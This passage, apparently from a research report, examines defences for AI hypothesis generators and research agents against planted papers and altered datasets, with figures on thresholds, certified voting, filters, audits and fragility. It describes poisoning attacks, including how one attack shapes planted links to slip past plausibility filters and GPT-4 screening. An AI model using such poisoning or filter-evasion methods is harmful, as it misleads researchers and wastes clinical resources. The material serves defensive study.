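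The effect of a minimum also depends on what the software counts. INDRA, a system from Harvard Medical School, combines entries from expert-made databases with the output of several programs that read papers. Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, used it to assemble about 900,000 distinct statements about human proteins, 63 percent of which rested on a single mention. A mention is one program's reading of one sentence, or one database entry. If three programs read the same planted sentence, that sentence alone could satisfy a minimum of three mentions. Counting papers instead of mentions prevents this.

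### What a threshold discards

In the gene–disease collection, a minimum of two papers would discard 68.5 percent of links, and a minimum of three would discard 82.2 percent. A minimum of five would discard an estimated 91 percent. This estimate assumes that, beyond three papers, the share of links with at least k papers falls roughly in proportion to k^−1.33, the rate Bachman and colleagues found for statements with at least k mentions.

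Many of the discarded links would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of links with one or two papers are true, 60 percent of those with three or four, and 80 percent of those with five or more. Out of 1,000 links with the same spread of papers as the gene–disease collection, 454 would be true and 546 false.

| Minimum number of papers | True links discarded | False links discarded | Links kept | Share of kept links that are true |
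|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 274 (60%) | 411 (75%) | 315 | 57% |
| 3 | 329 (72%) | 493 (90%) | 178 | 70% |
| 5 | 382 (84%) | 528 (97%) | 90 | 80% |

The graph becomes more reliable, but even a minimum of two papers per link removes more than half of its true links. Recent findings are the most likely to be lost, because other researchers have had little time to repeat them. About 40,000 of the single-paper links that Bravo and colleagues extracted dated from 2013. If 40 percent of those were true, a minimum of two would have excluded 16,000 true findings from that year.

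A hypothesis built on the ABC model needs two links, both of which must pass the threshold. If a third of all links pass, and each passes independently, a ninth of the two-link paths survive. In practice more would survive, because well-supported links cluster around well-studied concepts, but link prediction already favours those concepts.

A minimum-evidence threshold can exclude evidence that leads to a useful result. Requiring at least two papers would have removed the only one that directly supported Y-27632, the compound that led the researchers to ripasudil, Robin's best result.

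### How much a second paper adds

A threshold is worthwhile only if links supported by more papers are more often true. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested this on 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. It compared each claim with LINCS L1000, a large set of automated experiments that measured how cells respond to thousands of compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction.

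Of these claims, 45,624 had one supporting finding, 4,127 had two and 1,541 had three or more. Danchev and colleagues sorted the claims into five tiers using the same kind of calculation as in the belief-updating example, with a uniform prior. The last column of the table covers only claims whose effect was consistent across experimental conditions.

| Tier of support | Claims | Typical evidence | Replication compared with chance |
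|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | About seven papers in agreement | 45.5% more often |
| High | 1,083 | About three papers in agreement | 34.5% more often |
| Moderate | 3,743 | About two papers in agreement | 16.2% more often |
| Low | 46,064 | One paper, or papers evenly divided | 19.0% more often |
| Not supported | 77 | Most papers report the opposite | 28.9% less often |

Chance alone gives the right direction about half the time, so "45.5 percent more often" means that roughly 73 percent of claims replicated. Claims with two papers did no better than those with one. On this evidence, a minimum of two papers would discard 89 percent of the claims, and only those with three or more papers would be noticeably more reliable than the discarded ones. A minimum of three would select these more reliable claims but keep only 3 percent of the total.

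Well-supported claims had part of their advantage from the start. Among claims that eventually reached one of the top two tiers, the first published finding matched the experiments 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for claims in the low tier. Researchers may be more likely to follow up or publish correct results. If so, the number of papers is a useful sign of truth partly because nobody is trying to inflate it, and planted papers would make it less reliable.

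Requiring a minimum number of mentions also removes some errors made by the software. Bachman and colleagues checked statements extracted by a program called Reach against the original sentences. Reach had correctly extracted 57 of 119 statements with one mention (48 percent), 26 of 41 with two (63 percent) and 20 of 24 with ten (83 percent). These figures don't measure whether the statements were scientifically correct.

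Software can misread many papers in the same way. Another program counted ten papers on a statistical association between two genes, MAOA and MAOB, as evidence that their proteins bind to each other. *Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) reports that software extracted 150 claims about how the gene TP53 acts on the gene CDKN1A, and that an expert judged every one incorrect or ambiguous. No practical minimum would have removed that link, because so many claims supported it.

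### Counting laboratories and methods

Five papers from one laboratory can all repeat the same mistake. A stricter rule therefore counts independent sources, such as teams with no shared authors or experiments that use different methods.

Danchev and colleagues measured independence by comparing every pair of papers on a claim. The overlap between two papers is the number of authors they share divided by the number of different authors on both papers together. The independence score is

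independence = 1 − (sum of overlaps / number of pairs)

Suppose a claim has three papers. Two of them have four authors each and share two, an overlap of 0.5, and the third comes from a separate team. The score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the same team wrote all three, the score would be 0. The same formula works for methods and for the earlier papers that each paper cites.

Danchev and colleagues applied these scores to 2,493 claims with more than one supporting paper. Claims with the highest score for independent authors had 6.3 times the odds of replication of claims with the lowest. The ratio was also 6.3 for independent methods, and it was 5.5 for independent references. The odds of replication fell to about a third when a few people dominated research on a claim. A claim with many papers was about as likely to replicate as a claim with one if all its support came from such a centralised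 group.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when their authors overlap. Pairs of papers that shared at least one author agreed 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs from separate teams.

Belikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about claims that one gene affects another. Across all the claims they examined, the literature and the experiments hardly agreed, but agreement improved as they required more papers per claim. They then trained models to predict whether a published claim gave the right direction of effect. The models scored 0.77 and 0.74 on two collections, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claims were correct more often when several research communities had studied them, and less often when one community had produced most of the papers.

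That model had an easier task than catching a planted link, because it covered only pairs of genes for which the experiments had found an effect. A false paper may well report an effect where none exists, and models that had to predict whether there was any effect scored only 0.58 and 0.54. The most useful sign of a real effect was how many other genes the first gene was already known to influence, and relying on that sign would count against true claims about obscure genes.

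Danchev and colleagues found that claims in prominent journals replicated more often, but Belikov and colleagues found that the reputation of journals and institutions did not help predict which claims were right. Developers sometimes use journal rank to justify keeping links that rest on a single paper. Bravo and colleagues kept 62 percent of their links by combining the number of papers with the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, and a check against an existing database. The mixed evidence on prestige gives little reason to accept a high impact factor in place of confirmation by a second laboratory.

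Independence is hardest to establish for claims with little evidence, where it is needed most. Danchev and colleagues had to leave claims with only one paper out of this analysis because there were no pairs to compare. A rare disease may have only one or two laboratories working on it, so a rule that required three would never accept a new finding about it. Belikov and colleagues point out that scientists are more likely to replicate a popular claim for the hundredth time than an unpopular one for the second.

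An attacker can also make related papers look independent. A rule that counted research teams would have treated the five suspicious papers on the gene TPD52L2 as five sources. Counting distinct methods might have worked better because the papers' experiments were so alike, but only until paper mills varied their templates.

### Voting with a guarantee

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that a limited number of false documents cannot change the answer. They let each document influence at most one vote.

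For a model's training data, the method is to split the documents into separate groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns documents to groups, so adding a false one leaves the others where they were. It can change only one model's vote, and taking a vote from the leading answer and giving it to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The leading answer is therefore safe against k false documents if

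votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2k

If 100 models split 70 to 30, the gap is 40 and no 19 false documents can reverse the result.

That calculation assumes that most of the models have learned something about the question. If a disease has ten papers, at most ten of the 100 models were trained on one, and the rest must guess or abstain. If it has a single paper, at most one model was trained on it. If the other 99 abstain, the vote is one to nothing, and a false paper in another group makes it a tie. The guarantee also requires training many models, which is expensive, and each learns less because it gets only a fraction of the data.

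A similar method works for the passages a language model retrieves. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, RobustRAG, which has three steps.

1. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups.
2. The language model answers the question from each group separately.
3. The system counts how many of the answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

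RobustRAG counts a keyword only once per passage, however often the passage repeats it, so a planted passage can add only one to the count for its false keyword. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly when nobody attacked it, and an ordinary system answered 69 percent correctly. The researchers could prove that RobustRAG would answer 38 percent of the questions correctly whatever the attacker wrote. Their tests mostly allowed one planted passage among ten. Against two known kinds of attack, the attacker's success rate fell from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

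Xiang and colleagues state that an accurate answer is possible only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, unless the reader has some other source of knowledge. This is the same limit as the median's breakdown point of one half. In a simple vote with one passage in each group, ten genuine passages outvote nine planted ones, but one genuine passage loses to two planted ones. The guarantee is strongest on well-studied subjects and disappears on subjects with one or two papers.

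Voting also works less well for hypothesis generators than for systems that answer factual questions. If the papers on Raynaud's and those on fish oil fell into different groups, no group would contain both halves of Swanson's argument, so no answer would mention fish oil as a treatment. Developers could instead hold a separate vote on each link and combine the winners. That would preserve the ABC inference, but every link would need several papers for its vote to be meaningful.

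### Filters that judge plausibility

A filter can also examine what a paper reports instead of counting how many papers agree. Yang and colleagues tested two such defences against their own Scorpius attack, including the filter that removed suspicious links. Its strictest setting limited the attack but also rejected many real links, which made the software's predictions worse.

The other defence asked GPT-4 to pick out harmful abstracts, but 78.2 percent of the malicious ones still passed under its strict setting. People could not easily tell them from abstracts written by hand either. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might catch more, but they would also help an attacker write better abstracts.

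An attacker can prepare for a filter of this kind. Scorpius already favours false links that look plausible, and it can also discard every link that a known filter would reject, leaving those that look most like established science.

True but surprising links have no such advantage, because nobody designed them to fit. A plausibility score measures how well a link agrees with what the graph already contains, so an important discovery may score badly. The mistaken proposal to treat ALS with acetazolamide would probably score well, because strongly supported links led to it. True links involving obscure genes would often score badly, as they did in Bonner and colleagues' tests.

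Even a fairly accurate filter would remove far more real links than planted ones, because planted ones are probably rare. Suppose a graph has 10,000 real links and ten planted ones, and a filter rejects 80 percent of the planted links and 20 percent of the real ones. It would remove eight planted links and 2,000 real ones.

Waiting for other papers to confirm an unusual idea doesn't solve the problem, because researchers may not test it. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes software that writes scientific theories and then checks their predictions against recent papers. When the instructions emphasised novelty, the predictions appeared to be more speculative and less often tested in the literature. A filter that required confirmation would treat many of these untested predictions as if they had failed.

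### Labels instead of exclusion

Most of these drawbacks come from deleting links. A developer could instead keep every link and label it with the strength of its evidence, as Danchev and colleagues did with their five tiers. A proposal would take the label of its weakest link. If 200 papers reported that a drug blocks a protein but only one connected the protein to the disease, the user would see "one paper" beside the drug's name.

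A label can also be a number. Bachman and colleagues give each statement a belief score, which estimates the chance that the software read it correctly. For a single reading program, it is equivalent to

belief = (1 − s)(1 − rᵏ)

Here k is the number of mentions, r is the chance of a random misreading, and s is the chance of a systematic misreading, which more mentions will not correct. Setting s to 0.2 and r to 0.4 roughly matches the checks on Reach. Belief is then 0.48 after one mention, 0.67 after two and 0.75 after three, and never exceeds 0.8.

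A graded score avoids the sudden jump at a threshold. With a minimum of three papers, the third paper takes a link from no influence to full influence, whereas with a graded score the third mention adds only 0.08. But the first false paper has more influence under a graded score, because it gets 0.48 instead of being ignored. The score also can't be used to detect a false paper that the software has read correctly, because it measures only reading errors.

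Labels work well when a person reads the list and can decide what to do about weak evidence. If a disease has only ten papers, the user still gets some candidates with a warning, whereas a threshold might remove them all. Labels offer less protection when software sends its top proposals straight to a laboratory, unless the ranking takes the labels into account. They can also fail to show why a candidate ranks high. For example, they would not have shown that the gene TRG rose because of random links to other concepts.

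The reliability of a score depends on the records used to calculate it. Bravo and colleagues describe a score that combines the number of papers on a link with the number and quality of the databases that list it. The link between the gene BRCA1 and "breast carcinoma" scored 0.06, despite 1,966 papers on it, because the other databases listed it under "malignant neoplasm of breast". Under that name, it scored about 0.7.

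Software that predicts which findings will hold up could in principle supply better labels. The New York Times (2026) describes SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project's originator wanted something like a credit score for scientific findings. But *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three AI systems built to predict experts' judgements of replicability could not tell findings that replicated from those that did not. Users can check a label that gives only the number of papers and laboratories behind a link, although it predicts less.

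## Checking where evidence comes from and how fragile a result is

Counting papers does not distinguish planted ones from genuine ones. Developers can instead check where each source came from, or test which hypotheses would drop off the generator's list without it. In principle, neither approach needs a large literature, but some checks compare a source with related work, which may not exist for a new subject.

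### Auditing datasets

Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences against the altered datasets that had fooled research agents in their first experiment. They ran another 450 trials with the same three agents and five topics, always using the neutral one-sentence prompt. A third of the runs had no defence. In another third, the agent's instructions described it as an honest, critical and statistically careful scientist. In the last third, the agent had this scientist persona and also had to audit each dataset in five ways:

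1. Look for credible publications that cite or use the dataset.
2. Look at signs of use, such as downloads and stars.
3. Calculate simple statistics, such as the range and average, and look for anomalies.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same or a related topic.
5. Consider whether someone manipulated the dataset to distort results.

The agent then combined the five results into one risk rating.

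| Share of runs in which the agent | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a problem with the altered data | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |
| Used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Reported false findings, with or without caveats | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |

Agents still reported false findings without any caveat in 16.67 percent of runs with the persona alone and in none with the audit. They used the altered data in 60 of the 150 audited runs, but only 13 runs ended with false findings. An agent could analyse the data and then recognise the manipulation or leave out the results.

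The persona mainly made agents more cautious about their conclusions. With it, they recognised deliberate manipulation in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 58.67 percent under the audit. Different agents missed different cases, so counting a manipulation as caught if any of the three agents flagged it would have raised the audit's detection rate to 96 percent.

Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating from the agents, with an odds ratio of about 648, followed by statistical anomalies (145), missing publications (33) and weak signs of use (30). These figures show which checks most influenced the agents' ratings, not which were most accurate. The audit also led agents to advise against three genuine datasets, all of which contained real anomalies.

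### Whether an audit would work on a new subject

The audit would probably be weaker on a new subject, although this is an inference. A genuine first dataset may have no citing papers and nothing comparable to check it against, so a false one would not stand out. An agent that treats missing citations and comparisons as suspicious will reject genuine early work, but if it ignores them, it loses the check that most affected its rating. New datasets also have few downloads, and attackers can inflate the count. Gyevnár and colleagues note that three of the four platforms they used count an owner's own downloads, and that fake accounts are easy to create.

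In one result that points the other way, Claude recognised deliberate manipulation in 63 percent of runs on generative AI and motivation, the newest topic, but in only 30 percent on hiring discrimination. However, each figure comes from just 30 runs, pooled across all three conditions, and Codex did best on hiring discrimination. The attackers had also built every altered dataset from genuine data that the agents could find, whereas a planted paper about an obscure disease may have no genuine original to contradict it.

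The experiment tested datasets, and papers contain less for an auditor to check. The closest equivalent to the statistical check is the method Park and colleagues used to find DNA and RNA sequences that did not match their supposed targets. It works on a single paper, however small the literature, but it requires the full text, and the Scorpius attack needed only an abstract.

Judging the quality of the writing is a poor substitute for these checks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which language models rewrote 60 conference papers and other models reviewed both versions. A single automated rewrite raised the average score slightly, by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, even though rewriting adds no evidence.

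Developers can also label each piece of evidence with its source before a model reads it. *VerifiedLab* (2026) describes a system in which a team of AI agents accesses the literature through a "librarian", which returns records tagged with their source and a measure of reliability. Developers can use the tags to find and remove everything that came from one source, although a tag cannot show that a paper was written honestly.

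### How many papers hold a hypothesis up

Removing a source and recalculating the ranking shows how much a hypothesis depends on that source. One measure of fragility is the smallest number of papers whose removal would take the hypothesis off the first page.

Medical researchers already have a similar measure for clinical trials. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, define a trial's fragility index as the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose statistical significance. They calculate it by adding events, such as heart attacks, one at a time to the group that had fewer, until the P value reaches 0.05.

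In one example, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 on a placebo. The P value is 0.02, but one more heart attack in the drug group would raise the P value to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1. In a larger trial, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug and 250 of 4,000 on the placebo have heart attacks. The P value is also 0.02, but the fragility index is about 9.

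Across 399 trials in leading medical journals, all of which had reported a significant result, the median fragility index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. The median was 3 for the quarter of trials with the fewest events and 22 for the quarter with the most, so thin evidence was more fragile here too.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask what share of the data someone would have to remove to overturn a conclusion. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since there are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years. Their method instead estimates how much each observation contributes to the result, then removes the most influential ones until the conclusion is predicted to change. Repeating the analysis without those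 observations shows whether it actually does.

In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results Broderick and colleagues examined held when 5 or even 10 percent of the data was removed. They found that fragility depends on the size of an effect relative to the noise, and that more data does not necessarily eliminate it. A hypothesis based on a large literature may therefore still be fragile.

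Their shortcut is an influence function, an estimate that is least reliable when there are few papers. Small literatures hardly need a shortcut, though, because ten papers give only 1,023 combinations to remove, and a simple score can be recalculated for all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a generator scores a hypothesis by its weakest link, using the belief-updating formula (1 + s) / (2 + s + m), where s is the number of papers that support the link and m is the number that contradict it. A hypothesis needs a score of 0.6 to reach the first page. One paper supports the weakest link for drug X. For drug Y, 30 papers support the weakest link and ten contradict it.

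| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all papers | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Smallest number of papers whose removal takes it off the first page | 1 | 15 |
| Score after removing them | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The two drugs have similar scores but differ greatly in fragility. Drug Y would stay on the first page even if any 14 of its papers were removed, so 14 or fewer planted papers could not be the only reason it is there. Drug X might be there because of one planted paper or one genuine discovery, and we can't tell which from its fragility alone.

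Now suppose that 20 of the papers supporting drug Y come from one laboratory. Removing that laboratory's work lowers the score to 0.50, so drug Y, like drug X, depends on a single source. A useful report would therefore give the smallest number of laboratories, as well as the smallest number of papers, whose removal would overturn the result.

Like an evidence label, a fragility report leaves drug X on the list as a lead that needs checking.

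### Fragility in real rankings and reviews

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Broderick and colleagues' method to rankings. It studies websites where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The software starts with the closest pairs of models and looks for a small set of votes whose removal would make a model outside the top places overtake one inside them. On one such site, Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003 percent of the votes changed which model came first. A check of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

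The method also identifies the votes responsible, so people can inspect them. A similar check should work for Co-Scientist's tournament, which also ranks by pairwise comparison, though it would remove comparisons instead of papers. The check can miss fragile rankings, so passing it would not give the guarantee in the worked example. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same approach to measurements of gene activity.

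The best evidence from medical literature on how fragile results can be comes from retracted papers. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses (analyses that combine the results of several studies) after removing their retracted trials. The direction of the combined effect changed in 8.4 percent of them, and statistical significance changed in 16.0 percent. Most of the 3,902 had contained only one retracted trial.

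Retracted trials mattered more in meta-analyses with fewer studies. The odds of a change in direction were 2.63 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more (95 percent confidence interval, 1.29 to 5.38). The calculation excluded meta-analyses in which every trial had been retracted, and including them would probably have strengthened the pattern. This evidence from real papers supports the first half of the claim about thin evidence, although meta-analyses are not hypothesis generators and journals retract trials for many reasons.

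Not every study finds such large effects. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one sample of 229 meta-analyses whose results did not change significantly without the retracted work, and another sample of 22 in which more than half changed significantly.

Removing papers one at a time can also miss a problem that many of them share. Xu and colleagues give the example of 19 trials comparing two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Together, the trials showed a 36 percent higher risk of nausea in one group than in the other. Removing any one trial might have barely changed that result, but removing all the retracted ones left only three, which showed no clear difference.

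A fair test of how much a result depends on one study must also leave everything else unchanged. One influential review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19 included a large trial that reported over 90 percent fewer deaths and was later withdrawn. The reviewers repeated their analysis without it and said their results were largely unaffected. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they had also added data from three other studies and dropped another without declaring it.

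Testing a generated hypothesis by removing only the papers shown beside it could miss the paper the hypothesis depends on, as with the unrelated links that raised the gene TRG. For a language model, a fragility report would cover only what the model retrieved, not what it learned in training.

### Retractions, failed experiments and identities

Checking for retractions works on a literature of any size, because one notice is enough to remove a paper. But a language model can't do this from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models described between 82 and 88 percent of them as not retracted. They would probably do no better on obscure papers, which attract less comment.

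The models did much better when a paper's title began with "RETRACTED". Three such papers had entered Thelwall's comparison set by accident, and the models recognised them in eight of nine full-text tests. Developers should therefore look up each paper's retraction status in a database and include it in the model's input.

A lookup cannot find a false paper before somebody exposes it. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the median trial was retracted 21.3 months after publication, and a quarter took about seven and a half years or longer. Lookups would still prevent some errors, since 38.3 percent of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

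When a subject has few studies, removing the doubtful ones may leave almost no evidence. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) analysed four trials in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*. They rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, and had some concerns about the fourth.

Reports of failed experiments could fill part of the gap. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, calls the shortage of such reports the null result gap:

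gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

When other researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36 percent of the results held up. If 92 percent of hypotheses in psychology papers appear successful, which is a rough assumption, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can use. For an obscure disease, one record of a failed experiment might be the only evidence against a planted claim. But such a database would also need checks on where its records come from, since a competitor could invent failures to discredit a rival's drug.

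Identity checks are meant to stop one person from posing as several independent teams. A preprint server could require authors to prove who they are and where they work, which would make fake laboratories harder to create. This check does not depend on the size of the literature. However, paper mills sell authorship to real researchers, who would pass it. Requiring a publication record would exclude more impostors, but also newcomers, who may be among the few people willing to study a neglected disease.

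Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that when data are easy to invent but hard to collect, trusted third parties could certify that they are real. Certification would address whether somebody did the experiment, which checking an author's identity does not. But it would add work for small laboratories, and nobody has yet shown that it would stop planted papers.

### Experiments and the cost of a false lead

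Experiments can expose a false lead even on a little-studied subject, so the harm a planted hypothesis does depends largely on how much people spend on it before it is exposed.

Suppose a laboratory screen costs $10,000, a clinical trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of useless drugs pass the screen by chance. These prices are illustrative. The expected cost of one planted drug is

$10,000 + 0.05 × $10,000,000 = $510,000

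Sending the drug straight to a trial would cost $10 million. Nearly all of the $510,000 comes from the small chance of a false pass, so it pays to repeat a successful screen. If a second laboratory independently repeats the screen before any trial begins, the expected cost falls to

$10,000 + 0.05 × $10,000 + 0.0025 × $10,000,000 = $35,500

A false lead therefore does little harm when a cheap screen exists, the screen measures something relevant to patients, and another laboratory confirms any success. Under those conditions, developers can keep hypotheses that rest on one paper. However, a planted drug may still displace a better candidate, and that loss is larger when a team tests only a handful of drugs, as Robin's researchers did.

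Rare diseases often meet these conditions least well. There may be no good laboratory model of the disease, and a trial of a useless drug can enroll patients needed for another study. Checking where the evidence comes from is therefore worth much more before a trial than before a $10,000 screen.

A trial's result can also be wrong. Walsh and colleagues describe a trial of 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks, in which intravenous magnesium appeared to cut deaths by 24 percent. The result had a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.
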